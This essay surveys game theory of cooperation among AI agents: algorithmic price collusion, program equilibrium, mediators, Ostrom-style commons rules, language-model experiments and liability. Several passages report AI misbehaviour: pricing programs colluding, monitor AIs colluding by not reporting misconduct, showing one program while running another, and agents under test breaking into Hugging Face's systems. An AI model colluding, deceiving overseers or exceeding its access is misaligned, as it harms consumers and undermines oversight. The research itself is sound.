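Restricting data can also reduce competition. *Algorithm Pricing* cites a study of American apartment rents that found both harmful and beneficial effects on competition. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in a 2026 paper, summarised by Managerial Econ (2026), that sharing occupancy data can intensify competition. Firms that know how full their rivals are can set prices to compete in current conditions rather than average ones.

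Authorities could reach pricing programs that learn separately by forbidding certain pricing rules instead of looking for an agreement. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that punish a rival for cutting its price. Calvano and colleagues propose that courts and agencies obtain suspect programs and test them in a copy of the market concerned, which they couldn't do with a human manager.

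The experiments suggest how such tests could fail. Trained Q-learning programs largely stopped colluding when paired with unfamiliar programs, so an authority that tested each program alone could miss collusion between two that had learned together. A test for punishment might also clear GPT-4, which kept prices high but retaliated very little. With language models, the authority would need the exact prompt and model version, because changing a few words in the prompt changed prices substantially.

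Another approach is to make firms responsible for the result. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged, firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." But this approach doesn't settle which high prices count as an infringement when nobody has agreed to anything.

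*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that competition law cannot solve the problem of prices that rise without collusion, and proposes regulating when and how firms set prices. If the two ice sellers could change prices only every four weeks, a seller that undercut the other would keep its advantage for that long, and a two-day price war could no longer deter it. But the sellers could still collude by threatening a longer war, and boats could wait up to four weeks for a lower price after the cost of making ice fell.

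## Participants who can read each other's programs

The pricing programs in the last section had to infer from past prices how a rival would respond. People who want to cooperate have a similar difficulty, because neither side can prove beforehand what it will do. Many institutions exist to reduce this problem. A buyer can keep a seller's deposit if the seller doesn't deliver, and a court can order a partner to honour a contract. Two programs may need less help from institutions if each can read the other's code before they deal. Open-source game theory is the study of such dealings.

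### A promise written into a program

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two AI-managed charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against climate change at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and each dollar it spends cleaning its own town's streets at 3. The table shows what one fund gets, in tens of thousands of units.

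| | Other fund gives to the climate | Other fund cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| Give to the climate | 4 | 2 |
| Clean its own streets | 5 | 3 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cleaning the streets earns a fund 1 more whatever the other does, so both do it and get 3, although both would get 4 if neither did. Both funds are spending their last money, so neither can punish the other later.

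Now suppose each fund submits a program to choose for it, and each program receives the other's text before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that a computer can compare with other files. Applied to the funds, the program he proposed would give to the climate if the other program's text is identical to its own, and clean the streets otherwise.

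If both funds submit this program, each gets 4. If one submits anything else, the texts differ and the other fund's program cleans the streets, so the fund that switched gets 3 at best. Neither fund can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among the people who choose the programs.

He also proved a folk theorem, a result about how wide a range of outcomes can be equilibria. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it, programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold him down to. That minimum is 3 for each fund, so the theorem covers the outcome in which both get 4. It also covers one in which the first fund always gives to the climate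 and the second does so on the toss of a coin, so that the first averages 3 and the second 4.5. Both funds cleaning their streets is still an equilibrium too, so the funds have to settle on one of many equilibria.

### Programs that do not have to match

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it fails if someone adds a comment to one copy of the code, even though comments don't change what a program does. The two funds are unlikely to have identical code anyway, since each needs instructions about its own causes.

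A program can instead look for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares several designs that search for proofs up to some maximum length.

| Design | Rule | Two programs of this design |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defect unless there is a proof that the other will cooperate | Both cooperate |
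| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the other will defect | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if there is a proof that one's own cooperation implies the other's | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof that one's own cooperation implies the other's defection | Both defect |

These results hold when the maximum proof length is large enough. They are surprising because CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, looks friendlier than DUPOC. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, and about 95 per cent expected them to defect. It seems that each program would have to prove that the other had proved that the first had proved, and so on without end, so both searches would fail.

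Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two DUPOCs cooperate with each other. Under the theorem, if we can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then we can prove the statement itself. The statement that both DUPOCs cooperate meets this condition, because if it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate.

The argument avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."

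1. Suppose S has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so one can also prove that S has a proof. Together with S itself, this proves that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program finds the proof that the other will cooperate, and so it cooperates.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so these steps prove S.
4. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

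The same steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", show that two CUPODs defect against each other. The maximum proof length matters. A CUPOD limited to proofs of 10 characters would cooperate even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short.

Two DUPOCs can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and a DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so no opponent can exploit it. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between human organisations that let each other inspect their policies and staff. They advise an organisation to adopt a DUPOC-like policy before opening up, committing to cooperate once it knows that the other side will. Otherwise, organisations that have cooperated only because they could not predict each other might start to defect. It is uncertain how far the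 theorem applies to people, who do not reason by formal proof.

Proofs are also hard to find for some software. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program can still run the other participant's program to see what it does, but if each begins by running the other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this loop by cooperating with some small probability and otherwise doing what the other program does against it.

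Suppose two funds use this program with the probability set to 1 per cent. Each simulation starts another until one happens to cooperate outright, which takes about 100 simulations on average. All the others copy that choice, so both funds always give to the climate. A fund that always cleaned its streets instead would get 5 one time in a hundred and 3 otherwise. That averages 3.02, which is less than the 4 it would get if both funds gave to the climate.

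With three participants, each simulation would have to run two others, and the number of simulations could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

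### Language models as readers of code

A language model could read the other program and estimate what it will do, without a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes this as a practical form of program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read such code. The models saw 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

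That accuracy may be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each fund gives to the climate when its model predicts that the other is willing to cooperate, and the models err 12 per cent of the time in either direction. Two such funds average 3.88 each. A fund that always cleans its streets is misclassified as cooperative 12 per cent of the time and averages 3.24. With these payoffs, cooperating remains the better choice until the models err a third of the time. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to deceive a language model, and a fund that wanted to exploit the other would look for code that the other's model misclassifies.

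Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches, giving it access to the opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, and agents instructed to avoid deception lost only moderately to the deceptive ones. However, each match lasted ten rounds, so the programs could also respond to past moves. The agents analysed the opponent's code much less after the first match, so repetition may explain more of the cooperation than transparency does.

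### Mediators that act for those who delegate

Participants who cannot read each other's code may still be able to read the rules of a mediator, a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it and chooses their actions based on who has delegated. Suppose the mediator gives all the money to the climate if both funds delegate, and if only one does, spends that fund's money on its own streets. If the other fund delegates, a fund gets 4 by delegating and at most 3 by acting alone. If the other acts alone, delegating has the same result as cleaning the streets. Delegating is therefore a dominant strategy. But if both funds act alone, neither gains by being the only one to delegate, so they may never use the mediator.

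The mediator controls only the participants who delegate to it, so it can deter others from staying out only through what it does on behalf of those who delegate. One mistake can therefore harm a large group. In the road network described earlier, a free link lengthened 4,000 drivers' trips from 65 to 80 minutes. A navigation service could keep drivers off the link by threatening to send everyone over it if a single driver chose his own route. All 4,000 would then have a reason to delegate, but if one driver's phone battery died, everyone else's trip would take 15 minutes longer. If the service ignored a few absentees, drivers would want to be among them, because a lone user of the link needs only about 40 minutes.

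In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mediators with six language models in four games where individual and joint interests conflict, including the prisoner's dilemma. They also tested contracts, under which players pay each other depending on what they do. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates fully.

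| Arrangement | Average share of the gain from cooperation | Share after better-paid models replace the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column is a calculation, not an observation, of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. In this calculation, the incentives favour cooperation under both arrangements, but without either arrangement the more cooperative models disappear.

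With mediators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned 85 to 87 per cent of the possible gain, but GPT-4o earned only 24 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes recognised a dominant action, such as delegating, and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts produced a larger total but divided it less evenly. One version of Gemini earned 114 per cent of what it would have earned under full cooperation, and Claude earned 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times. Their software also carried out the winning mediator's plan or contract exactly every time, whereas real participants would have to trust someone to do that.

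### Choosing an agent's aims

Owners can choose their agents' aims as well as their behavior. Hadfield and Koh describe a preference selection game in which people first choose these aims and the agents then bargain. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that it can help to send a negotiator with different incentives from one's own, typically someone less eager for a deal. A person with exactly the right degree of stubbornness is hard to find, but an owner may be able to build that stubbornness into software.

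Suppose a sale would create a gain of 100 for a buyer and a seller to share. Each owns an agent and chooses the smallest share it will accept. The agents split equally whatever is left after both minimums. The table shows the first owner's share.

| | Other agent accepts anything | Other agent insists on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts anything | 50 | 20 |
| Agent insists on 60 | 80 | 0 |

An owner gains by insisting if the other does not, but if both insist there is no sale. If neither knows what the other will choose, in one equilibrium each insists 60 per cent of the time. The sale then fails in 36 per cent of cases, and each owner averages 32 instead of 50. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose agents' aims could lead to such a race to the bottom, in which bargainers destroy the surplus they are trying to divide.

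Readable code does not necessarily prevent this, because it makes threats as believable as promises. The first owner to publish an agent that cannot accept less than 60 leaves the other a choice between 20 and nothing. If both owners choose at the same time, each could submit a program that splits the gain equally with any program that will do the same and refuses all others, so insisting on 60 would earn nothing. This is another program equilibrium, but an owner who expects to publish first has little reason to agree to it.

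A platform can also limit which agents owners may use. *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two owners choose models for a negotiation, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens his bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second owner uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, getting 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second owner's payoff falls to 3.85, so he would probably oppose the ban.

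### Contracts, cartels and the code that runs

An ordinary contract is also a conditional commitment because, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out, each party's commitment to honour it depends on the other's. Courts help make such commitments believable. Programs that can read each other could do without courts for anything the programs carry out themselves, such as a payment or a transfer of fishing quota. A captain's program can commit to pay for ice on delivery, but someone still has to inspect the ice, because the program's code cannot show that it will arrive unmelted.

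Cartels could also do without courts, which generally refuse to enforce their agreements. In the earlier example, only the threat of a price war kept an ice seller from undercutting the other to earn 14 a week instead of 10. If each seller's program charges the high price only after verifying that the other will, a seller who tries to undercut earns at most the competitive profit of 6, starting in the first week. The sellers could then collude without the threat of a price war, even if they competed for only one week. Price-matching promises already work similarly. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites earlier research in which a promise to match competitors' prices makes the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

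Competition authorities may therefore want to limit how much rivals can learn about each other's programs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged as successful programs spread. Their main concern is AI systems that are supposed to check one another but could cooperate by agreeing not to report misconduct. An authority could require full access to such programs while hiding them from each other, although agents built on the same model might still predict one another fairly well.

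All these results assume that the code a participant shows is the code that runs. Critch and colleagues build this into their model by giving every program a valid copy of its own source. In practice, an ice seller could show a program that cooperates, run one that undercuts, and earn 14. Tennenholtz had in mind programs that run on a shared computer. A neutral host could run both sellers' programs, but the sellers would have to trust the host not to take a bribe.

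Inspectors could instead check the sellers' own machines. The condition from the fishery, g ≤ qF, applies here too. A seller gains 4 a week by swapping the program, so if inspectors catch one swap in ten, the fine must be at least 40 for each week. The enforcer then only has to judge whether the published program is running, rather than whether each promise was kept. If the program uses a language model, inspectors have to check the model's weights and any hidden instructions as well as the visible code, and check them again after every update.

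## Communities that punish rule-breakers themselves

If two fishing captains expect to meet again, each can decide how to act next season based on what the other does this season. They can do this even though they cannot inspect each other's intentions the way two programs can inspect each other's code. Many communities have protected fishing grounds, pastures and canals this way, with little help from courts.

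Suppose two captains share a bay and face a prisoner's dilemma each season. Each earns 3 if both keep to the catch limit and 1 if both exceed it. If only one exceeds it, that captain earns 5 and the other earns 0. Neither knows which season will be their last together. Each keeps to the limit until the other exceeds it, then retaliates by exceeding it every season from then on.

Let δ again be the discount factor, the weight given to next season. If he cooperates, he earns

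3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If he cheats, he earns 5 once and 1 in every later season:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The discount factor, δ, depends on a player's chance of returning as well as his patience. A newcomer who cares about next season as much as this one, but is only 40 per cent likely to return, has a δ of 0.4. Cooperating is worth 5 to him and cheating is worth 5.67, so he cheats. He is no greedier than the locals, and the same threat would deter him if he were at least 50 per cent likely to return.

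A deposit of 0.67 that the newcomer forfeits if he cheats would be just enough to close the gap. The captains could also retaliate together. If he is 40 per cent likely to meet the same captain again but 80 per cent likely to meet someone in the harbour who has heard what he did, his δ for collective retaliation is 0.8. But this works only if news of his cheating spreads and people recognise him.

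Permanent retaliation is also harsh on people who make mistakes. If each captain accidentally exceeds the limit once in a hundred seasons, a pair will cooperate for about fifty seasons on average and then never again. They can agree to forgive a breach after a few seasons of retaliation, but a shorter punishment deters only people with a higher δ.

| Seasons of retaliation after a breach | Smallest δ that deters cheating |
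|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| Permanent | 0.50 |

Regulars can therefore afford to be lenient with each other, while even the harshest retaliation will not deter someone who is just passing through.

### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems governed by their own users, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. Newcomers are most likely to undermine three of them: clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions.

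Clear boundaries mean that everyone knows who may use the resource. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1483 rule denied outsiders who bought land there any right to the communal pasture. Such a rule limits the number of users and keeps δ high, because people whose rights are worthless elsewhere expect to be back next year.

In the communities that lasted, the monitors were users or answered to the users. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line is already there and has good reason to check that his neighbour stops on time. Such monitoring takes almost no extra effort, but it depends on people working in the same place at the same hours. If a newcomer fishes at night with different gear, the newcomer and the other fishers do not see each other.

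Graduated sanctions start small and increase for serious or repeated offences. In Japanese villages studied by the political scientist Margaret McKean, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land might demand money and saké, while the village could ostracise or even banish the worst offenders. A light penalty shows an offender that others are watching, without driving away someone who made a mistake or had a bad year. But it works best on people who are likely to return, as the table above suggests, and banishment deters only those who want to stay.

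In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found good support for the principles overall. But most of the evidence comes from case studies, so it is hard to tell how much the principles produce cooperation and how much communities that already cooperate find them easier to adopt.

### Sea urchins and lobsters

In *Globalization, Roving Bandits, and Marine Resources* (2006), Fikret Berkes and colleagues describe what happens when the people using a resource do not stay in one place. They took the term "roving bandits" from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that settled bandits leave their victims enough to keep producing, while roving ones take everything. Their examples include sea urchins, whose roe is a delicacy in Japan. As stocks ran down in one place, buyers turned to another, and the fishery spread around the world.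 New markets appeared so quickly that buyers could empty a fishing ground before local people had made any rules for it.

Mobile buyers can also undermine cooperation among people who never leave. Suppose a captain will certainly stay in the bay but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that outsiders will empty it before next season. His δ is 0.4, the same as the passing stranger's, so he too takes what he can now.

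Maine's urchin fishery took off in 1987, peaked in 1993 and then declined steeply, but lobster fishers on the same coast had long been absorbing newcomers without losing the stock. The anthropologist James Acheson, who studied them from the 1970s, found that the fishers of each harbour formed a "gang" with its own territory. If a stranger set traps there, they might first warn him by tying knots around his buoys or leaving his traps open. If he persisted, they cut his traps loose. Newcomers who lived in the town, started with a few traps and left other people's gear alone could eventually join, although boys from local families found it much easier.

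The lobster fishers had territories and customs before the newcomers arrived, while hardly anyone had wanted the urchins before the Japanese market opened. Newcomers to a lobster harbour also came a few at a time and planned to stay. Perhaps most importantly, lobster fishers leave valuable traps unattended in the water for days, within their neighbours' reach, while urchin divers take their equipment home.

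This comparison has limits. Maine's lobster catches rose to record levels in the 2010s, but warmer water and the loss of predators such as cod probably helped. Legal size limits and protection for breeding females also applied to everyone, regardless of gang. The gangs enforced their own rules partly by cutting traps, which is illegal. Acheson also found that gangs that were easier to join caught fewer and smaller lobsters per trap than those, mainly around islands, that defended their boundaries most strictly.

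### Dropped names and erased records

Traders in a harbour can join in retaliating against a cheat only if they recognise him. Suppose strangers trade in random pairs on a website, with the same payoffs as the two captains, and can see what every name has done before. If they trust new names, a trader can cheat, earn 5, drop his name and return under a new one to earn 5 again. He needs only one name at a time, unlike someone who poses as several people at once.

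Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) offers a solution to this problem in which newcomers "pay their dues". A trader with a new name cooperates in his first round even though his established partner cheats him, so he earns 0. After that, established traders cooperate with him and he earns 3 a round. If he later cheats and changes his name, he gains 2 at once but loses 3 in the next round, when he is a newcomer again. That loss is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least two-thirds, compared with one-half when nobody can change names.

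Honest newcomers lose out too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Each such meeting also produces a total payoff of 5 instead of 6, so the community as a whole loses, even though its older members gain. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than this one. If nobody ever made a mistake, the community could welcome newcomers and threaten to stop after the first breach. It would never have to carry out that threat, whereas with mistakes it would have to do so repeatedly.

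An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would exclude people who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also proposed pseudonyms that are free but cannot be replaced, much like those that personhood credentials would provide. Newcomers could then expect good treatment from the start, because anyone with a new name would be new to the community.

A community also needs records that show why someone defected. When an established trader cheats a newcomer because custom requires it, a record that lists only his own moves makes him look like a rule-breaker. Tewolde and colleagues discuss the related problem of people who cooperate with everyone, including known cheats, and so leave the punishing to others. Observers can detect this only if they know whom those people were dealing with. People seem to judge each other mostly by the simpler kind of record, which lists only a person's own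 moves.

The economist Harry Pei studied what happens if participants keep their names but can erase entries from their own records. A trader who cheats can delete the evidence and look as good as he did before. He cooperates only while another good entry would improve his prospects, and once his record is good enough, he cheats every time. Pei proved that if participants stay long enough, they cheat almost all the time in every equilibrium. With stays of intermediate length, some cooperation can survive if a trader gains more by cheating against a cooperator than against another cheater, as he does here (2 compared with 1).

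Contrary to the usual advice, a longer stay can destroy cooperation when participants can edit the records, though it helps when the records are permanent. The simplest fix is probably to have someone other than the participants keep the records. Numbering the entries might also help, because a missing number would be suspicious.

AI agents make both problems worse, since an owner can copy, replace or rename one at almost no cost. Törnberg therefore argues that accountability must fall on identifiable operators, with records of what their agents did. An operator who launched a new agent would then keep the same reputation, and dues would apply only to new operators.

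### Language models on a shared lake

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, proposes applying Ostrom's principles to firms that use AI agents. But those principles came from studying people, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether language models respond to such rules as people do.

In the early experiments, the models could punish each other only through talk. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. The agents can therefore take a total of 50 tonnes every month indefinitely, but the stock is lost for good if it falls below 5 tonnes. The researchers also ran versions with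 a pasture and a polluted river.

The best of fifteen models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Most of the smaller models used it up in the first month or two. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

The researchers then added a fifth agent after the first four had had three months to establish a practice. The newcomer did not know what the others had done and was told to maximise its own profit. The number of runs that survived fell from eight out of fifteen (53 per cent) to five (33 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. But the average total catch per agent also fell by almost half, from 66.0 to 34.8, and the catches became much less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then held back after the others talked to it.

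Talk is less useful in a large anonymous group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three recent models write strategies as programs, some with instructions to serve the group and others to serve themselves. Each program saw only how many participants had cooperated in the previous round, so it couldn't single out a cheat. The researchers then simulated users who copied whichever assistants earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly.

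In one of the three games, contributing costs a participant 1 and adds 2 to a pot that everyone shares equally. The contributor gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Members of the larger group can retaliate only by withholding their own contributions, which punishes all 63 others, whether or not they cheated.

Stable partnerships seem to matter for models as well. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play and access to a partner's history both worked less well than contracts and mediators. Cooperation that depended on repetition dropped drastically when the co-players varied. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), however, reports that agents kept cooperating when their connections changed with their reputations. The two results may be compatible, because avoiding a cheat is usually easier than punishing one.

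### When the agents can punish

A common experiment on punishment puts four participants in a group for ten rounds. In each round, each participant gets 20 tokens and chooses how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four, so a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In one version, participants can then pay a token to remove three from someone else. When Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the experiment with people, this option raised contributions in the last round from about 3 tokens to 15.

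The option to punish made language models slightly less cooperative in Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Last-round contributions fell at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the mid-sized models punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more.

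In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found larger effects with twelve models that anyone can download. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by more than half of the 20 tokens. Contributions fell most among the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two that never used it. This is consistent with agents punishing the wrong targets, although he doesn't report whom they punished.

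Both studies used fairly small models that can run on a researcher's own computer, so their results may not apply to the leading models. Hadfield and Koh also warn that findings about one generation of AI agents may not hold for the next. But the studies show that a penalty large enough in theory to deter rule-breaking can still fail if participants don't connect it with the offence.

The same problem affects the threshold for δ. Bin Tareaf also ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the start of this section. People typically cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of rounds. None of the twelve models fell within that range, and most cooperated almost always or almost never. When he swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Calculating whether a participant would gain by cheating does little to predict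 its behaviour if its choice depends on which option is listed first. Teo's models also kept contributing in a round described in the prompt as the last, when nobody could retaliate afterwards.

In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, people chose each round between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group without sanctions. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but nearly everyone eventually joined it, and contributions there were high. This is another example of an institution absorbing outsiders, including people who had contributed little elsewhere.

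In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with seven agents over fifteen rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens to contribute or keep. Agents in the group with sanctions received another 20 for punishing and rewarding.

| Participants | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
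| People, 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did, but it hardly ever punished. A reward moved one token from the giver to the receiver, so the group lost nothing, while a punishment cost the group four tokens. Rewards are therefore cheaper as long as they work. But under rewards alone, an agent that has already decided to contribute nothing loses only the rewards it would have received. Groups that have never punished anyone also don't know whether their members would do it.

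The o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than the others. In its explanations, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing maximised its own payoff. The experiment ran in early 2025, and the difference may have narrowed since then because other models have become less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reason first.

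### Agents that write their own laws

Groups of AI agents can develop rules without anyone's help. Bin Tareaf found that, with most models, 24 agents who met in random pairs came to use the same name for something. This convention formation was his only finding that held up when he varied the set-up. Törnberg recounts that AI agents also formed conventions nobody had planned in the July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

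Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended GovSim so that its five agents could write laws as short programs, preview each law's effects and vote on it. Laws that passed took effect automatically and could set catch limits, impose fines, redistribute fish or exile a member. Each agent needed seven fish a round to survive. Rehm ran each of eight models five times and counted a run as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved.

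When the lake could feed everyone, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21). When the lake's sustainable catch shrank to 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five, the success rate was 2.5 per cent with laws and zero without them.

Almost 17 per cent of the agents' proposals would have exiled a member named in the preview, but only 1.6 per cent of those passed. To find out why, Rehm showed voters different versions of one exile law. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the exile would happen only in a later crisis. Voters who read the full code could work out what it would do, but they still preferred the delayed version. An exile rule may therefore be more likely to pass if the community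 votes on it before anyone knows whom it will exile.

Exile seemed to help only when it came early. All seven runs in which the first removal happened in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of six in which it happened halfway through or later. The numbers are small, and groups that could agree on a removal so early may already have been working better. When one agent could pass laws alone, every exile law passed, but the success rate rose to only 15 per cent.

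A shared reserve worked better. When the treasury started with 100 fish, eleven runs (27.5 per cent) succeeded, and all five agents survived in ten of them. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the fish, but they almost stopped proposing exile.

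## Courts, liability and the people who enforce the rules

A captain who is only passing through doesn't depend on local people's goodwill, but a court can still take his boat. That threat deters him only if the court can find him, he has something to lose and he could have acted otherwise. These conditions usually hold for captains, but AI agents may not meet any of them.

Arbel and colleagues tell a story about a digital assistant and its seventeen copies. The copies consult other companies' programs, and together they link the house to a defence contractor's network. When federal agents investigate three months later, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the link. The householder had only tapped "Yes" to a faster connection, so fining the householder would punish someone who could hardly have prevented the offence.

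### Offenders who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms who cannot pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Lawyers call them judgment-proof. If an offender owns W, a court cannot collect more than that, so the fishery's condition for deterrence becomes

g ≤ q × (F or W, whichever is smaller).

If cheating gains 100, the chance of detection is 0.2 and the fine is 600, the expected fine is 120, which is enough to deter cheating. An offender who owns only 300 expects to lose 60, so he still gains 40 on average by cheating. To deter him, the warden would have to catch one cheat in three. A court can jail a person who owns nothing, but it can't jail a company or a program.

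The same limit weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a company must pay for any damage its crewless boat causes, and the boat has a 10 per cent chance each year of ramming another boat and causing damage of 1,000. A sensor that costs 30 a year halves the risk. It prevents 50 of damage a year on average, so it is worth fitting. But if the company owns only 500, the sensor saves it just 25 a year, so it doesn't fit one. It would do so only if it owned at least 600.

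Poorer companies take more care under a negligence rule, which makes them pay only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Fitting the sensor then removes the risk of liability altogether, which is worth 30 a year to a company that owns 300. But the court has to know that a careful company would have fitted one, and new software may have no accepted standard of care.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the judgment-proof problem among providers of AI legal advice, many of which are young companies with little money to pay damages. Providers also often limit their liability by contract, and customers who chose AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer would find it hard to sue.

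### Three ways to bring AI agents under the law

Legislators could make a registered person or firm legally responsible for each agent, allow agents to own property and be sued, or require insurance. If an AI agent steers the crewless boat, each arrangement creates a different reason to fit the sensor, which still costs 30 a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving from the sensor to whoever decides | Fitted? |
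|---|---|---|
| An owner with 5,000 pays for all damage | 50 | Yes |
| The same owner pays only for foreseeable damage, and courts would call this accident unforeseeable | 0 | No |
| The agent is a legal person that owns 300 | 15 | No |
| The agent is a legal person that owns 700 | 35 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for 1,000, cheaper with a sensor | 50 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for 1,000 at one price for every boat | 0 | No |

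### An owner who answers for the agent

Registration gives the incentive to the person or firm that chose the AI agent, instructed it and can switch it off. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control. The law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, also limits an employer's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An owner who tells an AI agent to "go make $1 million" has barely specified which acts it has authority to take.

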